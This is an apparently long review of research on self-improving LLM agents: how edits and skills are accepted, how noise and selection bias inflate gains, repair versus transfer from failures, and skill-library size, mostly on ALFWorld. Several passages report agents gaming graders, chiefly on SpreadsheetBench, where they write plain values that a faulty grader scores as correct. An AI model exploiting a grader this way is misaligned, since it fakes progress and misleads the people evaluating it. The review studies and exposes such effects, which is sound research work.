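PACE (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation) replaces this rule with a betting game:

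1. Run the old and the new version on the same task. If both succeed or both fail, ignore the task.
2. Start with a wealth of 1. Multiply it by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds, and by 0.5 whenever only the old version does.
3. Keep the change as soon as the wealth reaches 20.
4. Reject the change if the tasks run out first.

A new version needs eight wins if it never loses, since 1.5⁷ is 17.1 and 1.5⁸ is 25.6. It needs ten wins if it loses once, and thirteen if it loses three times.

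With a threshold of 20, a new version that is no better than the old one has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. Each bet on such a version is at best fair, so the expected wealth never rises above 1. If the wealth reached 20 more than 5% of the time and betting stopped there, the average would exceed 1. This argument holds however often the researcher checks the running total, so the test can stop early and keep its 5% limit. An ordinary significance test would exceed its stated error rate if the researcher checked after every task and stopped at the first significant result.

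The 5% limit applies to each proposed change separately, as ZayxShawn states. In a run with a hundred worthless proposals, up to five could be accepted on average, and at least one quite likely would be. The proof also takes each proposal as given, whereas a real system writes its next proposal using the results of earlier ones on the same tasks. ZayxShawn makes no theoretical claim about this reuse of tasks and relies on experiments instead.

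The experiments used small Qwen2.5 models from 2024 on school mathematics problems. Another language model proposed edits to the agent's prompt, and the acceptance rule used the same 40 problems in every round to decide which edits to keep. A separate set of 120 problems tested whether the accepted edits had helped. In one setting, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known, large improvement. In the other, no large improvement was available, and the model's answers varied randomly.

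| Setting | Model size | Greedy: edits kept per run (share false) | PACE: edits kept per run | Accuracy change, greedy / PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large gain available | 1.5B | 3.4 (42%) | 1.0 | +57 / +57 points |
| One large gain available | 3B | 3.0 (30%) | 1.0 | +54 / +74 points |
| No large gain available | 0.5B | 20.7 (82%) | 0.3 | −5 / 0 points |
| No large gain available | 1.5B | 15.3 (72%) | 0.3 | −3 / −1 points |
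| No large gain available | 3B | 13.3 (100%) | 0.0 | 0 / 0 points |

An edit counts as false here if accuracy on the 120 problems stayed the same or fell, so many false edits were harmless. The 3B model lost no accuracy even though every edit that greedy acceptance kept was false. PACE's 20-point lead with the 3B model is also uncertain, because the five runs of greedy acceptance varied by 30 points. The most reliable finding is that greedy acceptance keeps many edits that do nothing. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well as PACE in these two settings, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring real evidence rather than from the betting game.

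PACE's caution can make it reject real improvements. In the earlier example of ten tasks with different results, a much better new version might win each task with a probability of 80%. Greedy acceptance would keep that version 97% of the time. PACE would keep it only if it won the first eight tasks, which happens 17% of the time. In the experiments, PACE captured 14 points of an 18-point gain when the harmful instruction was milder.

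SkillMAS's practice scores show the same trade-off. Its first update solved seven more tasks than the seed system. If it fixed seven and broke none, the wealth would end at 17.1, and PACE would reject an update that was very probably an improvement. No later update gained more than four tasks. But PACE would accept the final checkpoint in a direct comparison with the seed system, since even 16 tasks fixed and 4 broken give a final wealth of 41. Testing a series of updates against a fixed starting point can therefore detect an improvement that testing each update misses, although it doesn't show which update helped.

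ZayxShawn tested PACE only on prompt edits. PACE needs only paired successes and failures, so it could run on ALFWorld without modification, but these experiments don't show how it would affect a growing skill library.

### Gains too small to see and gains from the grader

Zeng and colleagues studied these problems on a much larger scale, with 1,030 learning runs across seven methods. They hypothesize that agents often fail to improve because the scores are too noisy to show which changes are good, and that proposing good changes is easier than identifying them.

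They separate two kinds of variation. One, σ, is how much the score changes when the same checkpoint attempts the same test again. The other, τ, is how much the true quality of the final checkpoint differs between learning runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points between two methods at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

N = 2 · ((1.96 + 0.84) / Δ)² · (τ² + σ²)

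runs. Across 171 results in nine papers on self-improving agents, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Detecting a lead of that size on ALFWorld takes about 19 runs per method. None of the 171 results came with an estimate of the variation, and only six were averages over more than one run.

The standard deviation of a single run on ALFWorld, calculated back from the 19 runs, is about 3.7 points. Confirming SkillMAS's one-point lead over Traj-Bootstrap would therefore take well over a hundred runs of each method, even allowing for a test set twice as large as the one in these experiments. A gain of 18 points, by contrast, is large enough to detect in one run.

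Single runs rank methods much more reliably on ALFWorld than on some other benchmarks. When four methods are ranked by one run each, the method with the best long-run average comes first 73% of the time on ALFWorld and 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, a set of difficult command-line tasks. Picking a method at random would find the best one 25% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues also measured selection bias directly on Terminal-Bench. They took every version of the agent from sixteen learning runs and tried it eight more times on each validation task. The agents had improved by 7 to 9 points on the scores that the methods used to choose versions, but the change on the new scores was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. Nearly all of the apparent progress came from selecting versions with lucky scores. But these methods used just 18 validation tasks with one attempt at each, so a single success was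 worth more than five points. Selection should be more reliable on ALFWorld's larger sets.

Large gains can also mislead because of quirks in the grading. Zeng and colleagues examined the biggest reported gains on twelve benchmarks and found that many came from such quirks. On SpreadsheetBench, where an agent edits spreadsheets, the grader released with one of the methods reads formulas as empty cells, so an agent that learns to write plain numbers will score far higher without getting better at spreadsheets. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the learned material raised the score from 43% to 72%, and a single sentence telling the agent to write values raised it to 69%. Once the grader recalculated formulas, the gain was under 6 points. Across all the benchmarks they repaired, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

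A held-out test does not protect against this, because the same grader scores the held-out tasks. Selecting a version by its score makes the problem worse, because a trick that works on most tasks produces a gain that stands out from the noise, whereas a modest real improvement may not.

Zeng and colleagues found no such shortcut on ALFWorld. The best methods that write prompts, skills or memories gained about 11 points on held-out tasks with each of three models. A short search procedure written by the researchers gained 14 points with GPT-5.4 nano, 8 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 3 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Methods that could rewrite the agent's code gained 16 to 32 points with Luna and DeepSeek, mainly because the initial agent remembered only its last two steps. One run that changed only this setting gained 29 points. The agents did get better at household tasks, but like the lamp rule in SkillMAS,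 these changes largely made up for one thing that was missing at the start.

### What later rounds add

More rounds give an agent more time to learn, but also more chances to get a lucky score. Liu and colleagues studied how much later rounds contribute in 14 combinations of three models and five benchmarks. They ran each combination three times, with the model revising its skill after seeing only successes, only failures, or both. They then chose one of the resulting skills by validation score and tested it on separate tasks.

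Of 388 revised skills, 55 set a new best on validation. Rounds 1 to 4 produced 38 of these from 167 revisions (23%), and later rounds produced 17 from 221 (8%). Some slowing is inevitable even if nothing improves, because a record gets harder to beat as attempts accumulate. But six of the eleven revised skills that Liu and colleagues selected came from rounds 6 to 9, so stopping after four rounds would have missed them.

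The six skills behind the late records all beat the starting skill on the test tasks, by 2.3 to 37.7 points. If the records were only luck, the gains should have been small. Of the five skills selected from earlier rounds, three improved and two got worse. The late skills' gains are good evidence that they were better than the starting skill, but not that the late rounds added much, because a skill from round 9 also includes whatever the agent learned in round 1. In one run on trivia questions, the agent answered 162 of 200 validation questions correctly in round 1 and 164 in round 9, a difference that could easily be noise, and none of the seven versions in between beat the first.

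The largest late gains may also be due in large part to how the benchmarks are graded. Four of the six late skills came from SpreadsheetBench and a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, and Zeng and colleagues traced most of the improvement on both to shortcuts. Liu and colleagues themselves report that one SpreadsheetBench skill improved after the model detected that formulas left the required cells empty.

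Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 on ALFWorld, with 200 tasks to learn from, 140 for validation and 134 for the test. These sizes suggest that they used the seen split to choose a skill and kept the unseen split for the final score, which is sensible because ALFWorld has no separate test set. Three of the 30 revisions set a new best on validation. The selected skill came from round 9 and raised the validation score from 116 to 121 of 140. It solved 120 of the 134 test tasks, compared with 117 for the starting skill. But one of the three runs produced no improvement and ended with the starting skill, so they tested that skill a second time, and it solved 119.

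## Learning from failures on ALFWorld: repair without transfer

An agent that fails a task, writes down a lesson and solves the task on a retry may have learned something that helps on other tasks, or only how to solve that one. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that could learn only from failed episodes would repair those failures and improve on new tasks, using ALFWorld and three other benchmarks. The agents repaired some of their failures but rarely got better at new tasks, and some got worse.

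The researchers in this October 2026 experiment specify clearly which ALFWorld tasks they held out. The agents learned from 3,693 tasks (the 3,553 training tasks and the 140 seen tasks), and the researchers reserved all 134 unseen tasks for scoring. At each checkpoint, they froze the agent's stored material and ran every held-out task once, with a limit of 30 steps. They also plot the scores of successive checkpoints instead of reporting only the best one.

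### Learning without being told the outcome

For each backbone, Zhao and colleagues first looked for tasks that it could not do. A plain ReAct agent with no stored experience got up to three attempts at each task in the pool, and only tasks that it failed all three times qualified. From these they drew about 200 tasks, balanced across ALFWorld's task types. The learning agent then went through this list once, starting with nothing stored. If S is the stored material and U is the agent's procedure for updating it, the rule after episode t is

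S_t = S_{t−1} if the episode succeeded

S_t = U(S_{t−1}, episode t) if it failed

The program running the experiment applies this rule but doesn't tell the agent whether it succeeded, or that it reflects only on failures. This setting is harder than that of SkillMAS and MemRL, which get a 1 or a 0 after every episode, because the model has to judge from the record alone whether the episode went well.

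Zhao and colleagues tested three learners, all of which leave the backbone's weights fixed:

- ReasoningBank writes short memory items after each episode and retrieves the relevant ones for a new task.
- SkillOpt keeps a single skill document. After each batch of episodes it proposes a limited number of edits, and it adopts the edited document only if this scores higher on a separate validation set.
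- Evo-Harness keeps general strategies together with procedures for particular kinds of task. After each batch, it reviews the candidate lessons and decides which to add, merge or discard.

SkillOpt's validation step uses the greedy acceptance that PACE is meant to replace. The step also lets in a little information about success, because SkillOpt uses validation scores to choose which edits to keep, even though the agent never reads those scores.

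To measure repair, the researchers froze the stored material right after each update and gave the agent one more attempt at the failed tasks that the update was based on. The repair rate is the share of these retries that succeed. Each retry uses the same room with the objects in the same places, so a note that the statue is on shelf 1 would be enough for a repair.

The three learners' repair rates are not directly comparable. ReasoningBank gets a retry after every memory update, but SkillOpt gets one only after an edit that has passed validation, and Evo-Harness only after a batch that changed its stored guidance.

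### Little change on the 134 unseen tasks

Each learner ran with eight backbones, from Qwen3.5-4B to larger models such as GLM-5.1. On ALFWorld, all three learners repaired some of the source tasks, but scores on unseen tasks showed limited gains, and some fell as experience accumulated. For example, Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt repaired more tasks than Qwen3.5-4B did, but its score on unseen tasks fell. SkillOpt's scores on unseen tasks varied less than those of the other two learners, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its validation step.

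More experience did not help when the list was extended to 800 tasks for three of the backbones, again using only tasks that each backbone had failed three times. Qwen3.5-27B with Evo-Harness declined further, and Qwen3.5-4B with SkillOpt levelled off.

The text gives exact scores for the web benchmarks, where the pattern is similar:

| Benchmark, learner and backbone | Held-out score before | Held-out score after |
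|---|---|---|
| Reddit tasks, ReasoningBank, Qwen3.5-4B | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Reddit tasks, ReasoningBank, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.6% | 48.1% |
| Shop administration, ReasoningBank, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| WebShop, Evo-Harness, GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| WebShop, SkillOpt, GLM-5.1 | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| WebShop, SkillOpt, Qwen3.5-27B | 21.6 | 32.2 |

The WebShop figures are average scores out of 100, because that benchmark gives partial credit for buying a product that meets some of the requirements. The last row is an exception to the pattern, with a gain of more than ten points.

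Individual rows are weak evidence. The large drop in the first row is a fall from seven solved tasks to two, out of only 27 held-out Reddit tasks. Even if the agent lost five tasks and gained none, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.06. The finding is more convincing as a pattern across many combinations of learner and backbone.

There is also a difference of scale between repair and transfer that makes transfer look weaker than it is. The repair rate is a share of tasks that the agent has failed, whereas the held-out score covers all 134 tasks, including those it could already do. If the agent starts with a success rate of s and its lessons fix a share r of its failures, the held-out score rises by at most

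r · (1 − s)

The long runs give some idea of s. Each of their three backbones failed at least 800 of the 3,693 tasks three times in a row, so each must fail roughly 22% of the time or more. At 22%, a backbone would fail about 29 of the 134 unseen tasks. Lessons that fixed 15% of those failures would add about four successes, or three percentage points. If the noise is like that measured by Zeng and colleagues, two runs of the same checkpoint could differ by about that much by chance. A single flat curve therefore can't rule out that lessons help with new failures as often as with old ones.

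But a benefit of that size should still raise most of the 24 ALFWorld curves. Lessons can also hurt performance on tasks the agent already solves, and the declines suggest that some did.

### How many repairs need no learning

Requiring three failures filters out only some of the tasks that an agent could solve by luck on a retry, although Zhao and colleagues write that it filters them out. If an agent solves a task 20% of the time, it fails three attempts in a row with probability 0.8³, or 51%, so about half of such tasks get onto the list. When the agent then retries one of them, it has a 20% chance of a "repair" even if it has learned nothing.

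The actual procedure is slightly stricter, because the agent gets a retry only after it has failed the task a fourth time, during learning. For tasks with success probabilities pᵢ, the expected repair rate without any learning is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)⁴ / Σ (1 − pᵢ)⁴

Suppose half the tasks in a pool of 200 are impossible for the agent, and it has a 20% chance of solving each of the others on any attempt. After four failures, 141 tasks would be left, and the agent would repair about 8 of those (6%) by luck on the next attempt. If the success probabilities were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would repair one in six of the remaining tasks (17%) by luck.

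Zhao and colleagues report repair rates of 3.5% to 15.4% on the web navigation tasks. Luck alone could produce rates in much of that range, though the rate it produces is probably near the low end. The Pass@10 results for MemRL suggested that agents solve many tasks either nearly always or almost never, and such tasks produce few lucky repairs.

The right control is to retry the same tasks with no stored lessons. Zhao and colleagues did this in five settings. They ran Qwen3.5-27B with ReasoningBank on ALFWorld and τ²-Bench-Verified, a customer-service benchmark, and GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness on those two and WebShop. In each setting, they tested the agent on the same tasks with all lessons, with only the correct ones and with none, so luck affects all three conditions alike.

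This covers five of the 96 combinations of benchmark, learner and backbone in the main experiments (counting each website separately). None of the five uses SkillOpt or is an 800-task run. Zhao and colleagues write that keeping only correct lessons "modestly improves" repair in all five settings, but it is unclear from that sentence whether they are comparing this with keeping all lessons or none. Outside these settings, the repair rate is an upper limit on what the lessons contributed.

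Luck inflates the repair rate but not the held-out scores, which come from a fixed set of tasks that weren't chosen because agents had failed them before. So the evidence that transfer was weak is unaffected. The contrast in the paper's title is less certain, because if many of the repairs were luck, the agents weren't learning much about the old tasks either.

### A lesson from a lost statue

In one of the printed ALFWorld episodes, the task is "look at statue under the desklamp". The agent spent its first 20 steps on ten drawers. It then walked to shelf 1, where the statue was, but left it there and went on looking for the lamp. It was still searching when it reached the 30-step limit.

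ReasoningBank drew the lesson that an agent should search every container of one type, in numerical order, before trying another type. The agent had spent two-thirds of its available steps on the drawers and should have picked up the statue when it found it, yet the memory describes the search as successful and disciplined. The advice is nearly the opposite of SkillMAS's search skill, which puts open surfaces before closed containers.

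Zhao and colleagues hired three annotators to look for four kinds of error in such updates. In a false success, the lesson recommends something that contributed to the failure, as with the statue. In misattribution, the agent blames the wrong cause. In distortion, a correct observation loses a condition or becomes too certain when the agent stores it. In one WebShop episode, the agent noticed that it had to return to the search page before searching again, but it stored a rule to go back from every results page, which would stop it from ever opening a product. In harmful guidance, a wrong conclusion becomes a direct instruction that is likely to cause more failures.

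For ALFWorld, the annotators found these errors in the following shares of updates:

| Backbone and learner | False success | Misattribution | Distortion | Harmful guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, ReasoningBank | 41.3% | 46.5% | 32.6% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | 43.8% | 39.7% | 28.8% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Evo-Harness | 29.9% | 38.6% | 31.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 21.2% | 31.0% | 25.7% | 23.9% |

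One update can have several errors, so the rows don't add up to a total error rate. At least 46.5% of the ReasoningBank updates were faulty, and the true share could be much higher. The stronger model made fewer mistakes of every kind, but at least 31% of its updates were still faulty. Assigning errors to these categories takes a good deal of judgement, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed.

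The high rate of false successes is partly due to the setting. A model told that the statue episode had failed would probably be less likely to describe the search as a success.

Bad lessons explain only part of the failure to transfer. In the five settings with the no-lesson control, Zhao and colleagues also removed every lesson that had not passed a manual check, but in four of them the final held-out score was still no better than with no lessons. They found that the correct lessons remained tied to the steps and conditions of the task they came from. The agents may also have used these lessons poorly. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* reports that agents consistently depend on raw records of past episodes but often ignore or misread condensed versions.

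### What changes when agents learn from successes

Zhao and colleagues then let ReasoningBank and SkillOpt learn from successful episodes, using Qwen3.5-27B throughout. In one condition, the methods learned only from successes, on tasks that the backbone had solved in all three preliminary attempts. On ALFWorld and τ²-Bench-Verified, this raised held-out scores more than learning from failures alone did. Learning from both successes and failures on a random mix of tasks also helped, though generally less. On all four websites, learning only from successes gave the highest final held-out score.

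Better information about the failures helped less. In another condition, the agent could read the benchmark's verdict. For one failed ALFWorld task, the verdict was that two of the requirements for success, an object being switched on and an object being held, were not met. This is a very clear hint about the lamp rule, which accounted for half of SkillMAS's gain, yet such feedback produced only limited gains on held-out tasks. Letting the agent return to the environment for 10 more turns to investigate what had gone wrong also produced only limited gains, and 20 turns were only slightly better.

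A plausible reason is that a failed episode rules out one way of doing a task and leaves many others, while a successful one contains a complete procedure. But the successes came from tasks the backbone found easy and the failures from tasks it found very hard, so task difficulty varied along with the outcome. The conditions could also differ in how often the agent updated its stored material. A better test would use tasks the agent solves about half the time and let it learn from either the successful or the failed attempts at those same tasks.

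The negative result therefore doesn't apply to most agents with reported ALFWorld results. Sarukkai and colleagues, for example, got their large gain from successful episodes alone. SkillMAS and MemRL learn from both successes and failures, and are told which is which. Even ReasoningBank was at a disadvantage here, since *ReasoningBank* presents it as a method for learning from successes as well as failures. The result does matter for agents starting a difficult new job, when they have few successes to learn from and no reliable check on their work.

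### The never-updating agent and the library-off test

One faulty lesson in the customer-service tasks was to hand a customer over to a human after three failed explanations. In two later episodes, the agent cited this rule, handed the customer over with several possible repairs still untried, and failed. Zhao and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the rule caused the failures, because they did not rerun the episodes without it.

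*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds such reruns into EvoPathBench, a benchmark based on simulated trading. An agent makes three rounds of trading decisions over 24 market steps, and its score is its return minus penalties for breaking trading limits or letting its wealth fall too far below its peak. The agent gets five learning episodes. At each of six checkpoints, the researchers freeze a copy of its stored material and test that copy on held-out episodes.

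They compare each score with two others. The first comes from an agent that goes through the same learning episodes but never updates anything. The second comes from a library-off test of the same checkpoint. Writing Y for the score on a held-out episode, the two measures are

CEG = average of (Y_with library − Y_never updated)

SUE = average of (Y_with library − Y_library off)

Capability evolution gain (CEG) measures the total effect of learning. The state-use effect (SUE) measures the part that depends on having the stored material available during the task. The scores in each pair come from the same episode at the same checkpoint, so an easy market raises both and its effect cancels out.

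SkillMAS on ALFWorld shows why an agent may need both. Its seed system, which plays the part of the never-updating agent, solved 102 of the 134 unseen tasks, and the round-5 checkpoint solved 126. Pan and colleagues ran no library-off test, but suppose the checkpoint had solved 114 tasks without its skills. Then

CEG = (126 − 102) / 134 = 17.9 points

SUE = (126 − 114) / 134 = 9.0 points

About half of the gain would depend on the skill library, and the rest would presumably come from the three new workers.

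SkillMAS started with five seed skills, so turning off the whole library would also remove its makers' own work. To isolate the learned skills, the test should reset the checkpoint's library to those five. If the new workers' prompts assume that certain skills exist, removing those skills could break a program that would otherwise have worked without them, and the SUE would then be too high.

In EvoPathBench, only an agent's stored material changes, so an agent with its library off should perform like one that never updated. An agent's gain over the never-updating agent should therefore match its library-off effect, apart from noise, but the two agree only roughly. SkillOpt's average gain is 0.25 if its two kinds of held-out episode count equally, while its library-off effect is −0.03. Differences of a few tenths between methods on this benchmark probably mean little.

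The never-updating agent also helps measure forgetting. Lin and colleagues tested agents on one type of market, let them learn from three other types and then repeated the first test. Scores fell in 21.3% of cases with SkillBoost, a method that tries several versions of its skill document at each update, and in 23.6% of cases with the never-updating agent, which had learned nothing it could forget. The lower scores with SkillBoost therefore do not by themselves show forgetting.

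### Similar markets and shifted ones

EvoPathBench has two kinds of held-out episode for measuring transfer. Similar episodes have new price paths and parameters. Shifted episodes also change how the agent sees the market or which opponents it trades against. The gains over the never-updating agent for the five methods that write skills were:

| Method | Similar episodes | Shifted episodes | Library-off effect |
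|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | 1.60 | 0.54 | 1.24 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| SkillOpt | 0.76 | −0.27 | −0.03 |
| SkillGrad | 0.56 | −0.38 | 0.01 |
| SkillX | 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.09 |

All five methods did worse on the shifted episodes, and three scored below an agent that had learned nothing. The first column alone would show all five as improvements.

ALFWorld's unseen split is closer to the similar episodes, since its rooms are new but its types of task are not. The trading scores show that an agent can improve on familiar types of task while getting worse on others, which can't be checked on ALFWorld's standard splits. The trading scores can't show how much of an ALFWorld gain would carry over to a new type of task or a different set of commands.

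Results also depend on the particular learning run. Lin and colleagues gave SkillOpt the same five learning episodes in three different orders. Its final gain was 5.6 in the original order, −3.9 in reverse and 0.9 in a third order. They also ran one SkillBoost checkpoint 50 times each on one similar and one shifted episode. It beat the never-updating agent in 43 runs on the similar episode but did worse in 48 runs on the shifted one. The repeated runs made it clear that this checkpoint was bad at the shifted episode, although SkillBoost's average gain on such episodes was positive.

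### Retries and later tasks in EvoLink-Bench

*EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates repair from reuse in long sequences of office, programming and data tasks, some of which depend on the results of earlier ones. An agent can submit its work up to three times per task and gets feedback after a failed submission. Among the runs that used a retry, 24.75% eventually passed with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the backbone and 27.63% with GLM-5.3. The agents could update their memories and skills only after the last submission, so none of these repairs involved a lesson saved for later tasks.

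Chen and colleagues looked for reuse by comparing agents that could update their stored material with the same agents with updates off. The final 30 tasks each required a skill the agent had practised earlier. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, an agent called Adaptive Auto-Harness scored only 1.2 points higher with updates on across all tasks of this kind, but 13.3 points higher on the final 30.

That is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because agents that didn't learn also scored higher. On the same tasks, with the same backbone, DeepSeek Harness scored 7.7 points higher with updates "on", although it has no learning procedure. Hermes scored 13.9 points higher, although the records show no change in its saved memories and skills. The runs used several software versions and were not certified to have equal budgets, which may explain such differences. Chen and colleagues ran neither repeated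 trials nor tests with the saved lessons removed, and they say that their results can't establish whether any particular update helped.

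## How the number of skills relates to success on ALFWorld

In SkillMAS's ALFWorld rounds, the skill library and the success rate rose together. The agent had 5 active skills in round 0, then 7, 9, 11, 11 and 13, while its practice score rose from 54 to 66 of 70. The correlation between skill count and practice score is 0.91. But success also has a correlation of 0.90 with the number of workers, which rose from two to four, and 0.86 with the round number. Because there were only six rounds and everything increased together, we can't tell from these figures which change helped.

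The agent's success varied slightly between rounds with the same number of skills. On ALFWorld, it solved 63 tasks in one round and 62 in the next, both with 11 skills. On operating-system tasks, it solved 78 of 100 and then 75, both with ten skills. Pan and colleagues cite the operating-system results as a reason not to equate skill count with success. But both differences are small enough to be noise, so they could occur even if the number of skills fully determined how good the agent was.

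The results on τ-Bench Retail, the customer-service benchmark, are more informative. There, SkillMAS had a single agent with six seed skills, including keeping a record of the customer's orders, item numbers and planned changes, and checking that an order's status allows a change before making it. Success rose from 43 to 51 of the 74 practice tasks while the count stayed at six, so a larger library did not cause the rise. Pan and colleagues credit better use of the existing skills, but it could also be luck. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.3 in the least favourable case and 0.008 in the most favourable.

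Pan and colleagues then added a second worker to check changes before the agent made them, and the number of practised tasks solved fell from 51 to 32 out of 74. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since the p-value is about 0.03 even in the least favourable case. They kept the single agent, which solved 80 of the 114 tasks overall. If it again solved 51 of the practised tasks, it solved 29 of the other 40 (72.5%), so it did about as well on tasks it had not practised.

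### What an auditor can learn from the count

Pan and colleagues call the skill count "an interpretability signal, not the claim itself". The count quickly shows whether the library is growing and whether a person could still read all of it. A person could read thirteen short skills in a few minutes, but not several thousand. If the system keeps writing skills while the count stays level, it must be deleting, merging or rejecting some. Counts for each worker also roughly show how the system divides the work.

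The number of skills leaves out how long they are, how much they overlap, whether their advice is right and whether the agent uses them. Of the 13 ALFWorld skills, two are about cooling, two about examining objects, and two are general procedures for picking things up and placing them. One of these general procedures belongs to two workers, so adding up the workers' lists would count it twice. The mistaken lesson that ReasoningBank drew from the lost statue would raise a count by one, just as the lamp rule would.

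A skill count also doesn't show how many skills were replaced. On operating-system tasks, SkillMAS went from four skills to ten, but it may have added more than six. Pan and colleagues describe the ten skills in the selected checkpoint as "case-learned". If that applies to all of them, the system wrote at least ten skills and dropped all four seed skills. Similarly, SkillMAS added an appliance worker in round 3 on ALFWorld, yet the total number of workers stayed at four, so either another worker disappeared or one of the figures is wrong.

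The timing of the count also matters. The count rises by two in the selected round. As with the log-counting skill, the names of two ALFWorld skills suggest that the system wrote them only after that round's episodes. If these are the two new skills, the agent solved 63, 62 and 66 tasks in three rounds with the same 11 skills.

### The same skills with different workers

Pan and colleagues also took the final skill library and the final workers apart and combined each with the other half of the seed system. They ran all four combinations on the 134 unseen tasks:

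| | Seed workers | Final workers |
|---|---|---|
| Seed skills | 102 (76.1%) | 67 (50.0%) |
| Final skills | 92 (68.7%) | 126 (94.0%) |

With the same 13 skills, one set of workers solved 126 tasks and the other solved 92. This is the clearest evidence in the SkillMAS results that the number of skills doesn't determine how well the agent does.

Both mixed versions scored below the seed system. The drop from 102 to 92 could be luck, with a p-value of about 0.3 in the least favourable case, but the drop from 102 to 67 is very unlikely to be (0.0006). Pan and colleagues suggest that the larger library overloaded the seed workers, and that the specialised workers lacked the procedures they needed. Both explanations are plausible because the skills and the workers had developed together. An appliance worker, for instance, expects another worker to have found the object. Checking which skills the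 workers received and followed in the failed episodes would help test these explanations.

The four scores can't meaningfully divide the 24-task gain between skills and workers, because the effect of each depends so much on the other. The new skills lowered the score by 10 tasks with the seed workers but raised it by 59 with the final workers. The final workers lowered it by 35 with the old skills but raised it by 34 with the new ones. Averaging each pair attributes 24.5 tasks to the skills and −0.5 to the workers. These averages add up to the right total, but they credit the skills with the whole gain even though adding the new skills alone lowered the score.

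The mixed versions also had no chance to adapt. If SkillMAS had kept its seed workers for all five rounds, it would have written skills for those workers and might have scored much higher than 92. Pan and colleagues call their experiment a stress test. A fair test would run the whole learning process with the workers frozen, run it again with the skills frozen, and compare both with the full system over several repetitions.

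### When training changes the value of a skill

Unlike SkillMAS, several systems from 2026 train the backbone with reinforcement learning while the library changes. The agent attempts each task several times, and training makes the actions in the more successful attempts more likely. A skill that helps at the start can become unnecessary once the model learns to do the same thing without it.

SkillRL keeps adding skills, whereas Skill0 gradually removes them until the model works without any. In *Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran both systems with the small Qwen3-4B model and compared them with their own system, SLIM, which can add and remove skills.

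Every ten training steps, SLIM tests up to four frequently used skills on validation tasks. For a skill s, it computes

Δ(s) = success with all active skills − success with all active skills except s

using only the tasks for which the agent would receive s. It keeps the skill if Δ is clearly positive, and removes it if Δ stays near or below zero after enough use. If tasks keep failing, it has another model write a new skill. In one test, removing a rarely used cleaning skill lowered success on its tasks by 25 points, while removing a much more common skill lowered it by only 6. Two skills with the same advice could each appear useless because the other is still there, so SLIM measures again after every removal.

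SkillRL, Skill0 and SLIM each started with a library of 38 skills. SkillRL's library grew to 73 skills, and its agent solved 75.0% of the ALFWorld test tasks. Skill0's shrank to zero, and its agent solved 74.2%. SLIM's grew to 46 and then shrank to 21, and its agent solved 87.5%. These percentages match whole numbers out of 128 episodes, so SLIM solved 16 more tasks than SkillRL. SLIM also had the highest average across three training runs.

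The trained SLIM model solved 72.7% of tasks without its 21 skills, about 15 points less than with them. This drop shows that the agent still depended on the skills, but it may overstate how much useful information they contain, because SLIM trained the model with skills in its prompt and removing them also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation.

Shen and colleagues tried to separate the number of skills from the choice of skills. A version that always kept 38 skills, removing the least recently used one whenever it added another, solved 75.6% of tasks. They conclude that SLIM's advantage doesn't come only from limiting the number of skills. But SLIM ended with 21 skills, so the two versions differed in both number and choice. A version held at 21 would be a better control. There is better evidence that the choice matters from another version, which kept or deleted skills at random and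 solved 68.8%, the same as ordinary training with the initial skills.

### Libraries of 100 and 5,000 skills

*SkillForge* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the other 2026 system of the same name) tracks how often the agent succeeds when each skill is in its prompt. It removes skills with low success rates and has another model write variants of middling ones. On ALFWorld, it ended with 100 skills and 92.4% success, compared with 132 skills and 91.4% success without removals.

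Ge and colleagues take this as evidence that larger libraries are not necessarily better, but a one-point difference amounts to little more than one of their 130 test tasks. They trained each version only once and repeated only the evaluation. Two versions that both ended with the original 44 skills scored 89.8% and 91.8%, a larger difference than the one between 100 and 132 skills. The gap between the larger and smaller libraries is somewhat wider on WebShop, where the agent solved 78.4% of tasks with 95 skills and 75.9% with 121. It is also unclear which ALFWorld tasks they used, because they describe all 130 as unseen but list 26 heating tasks, and ALFWorld's unseen split has only 23.

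At the other extreme, *Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows up to 5,000 skills. Its agent writes a new skill after every attempt and stores it if the attempt succeeded. The library had 915 skills after 20 training steps and 3,899 after 60, and had reached its limit by step 100. The full system solved 97.5% of the ALFWorld test tasks, averaged over three runs. Two other versions also filled their libraries but solved fewer tasks. One stored raw records instead of condensed skills and solved 92.4%, and the other didn't learn which skills to select and solved 91.8%.

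*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) ended with a library of about 200 entries, which puts it between these two in size. It gives each skill a checklist of observable behavior the agent should show when it follows the skill. If an episode passes the checklist but the task fails, or the reverse, the system may revise the skill.

The following table compares the final libraries. SkillRL, Skill0 and SLIM used Qwen3-4B, and the others used the older Qwen2.5-7B.

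| System and version | Skills at the end | Success with final library |
|---|---|---|
| Skill0 | 0 | 74.2% |
| SLIM | 21 | 87.5% |
| SLIM, fixed number of skills | 38 | 75.6% |
| SkillRL | 73 | 75.0% |
| SkillForge, no additions or removals | 44 | 89.8% |
| SkillForge, no new variants | 44 | 91.8% |
| SkillForge | 100 | 92.4% |
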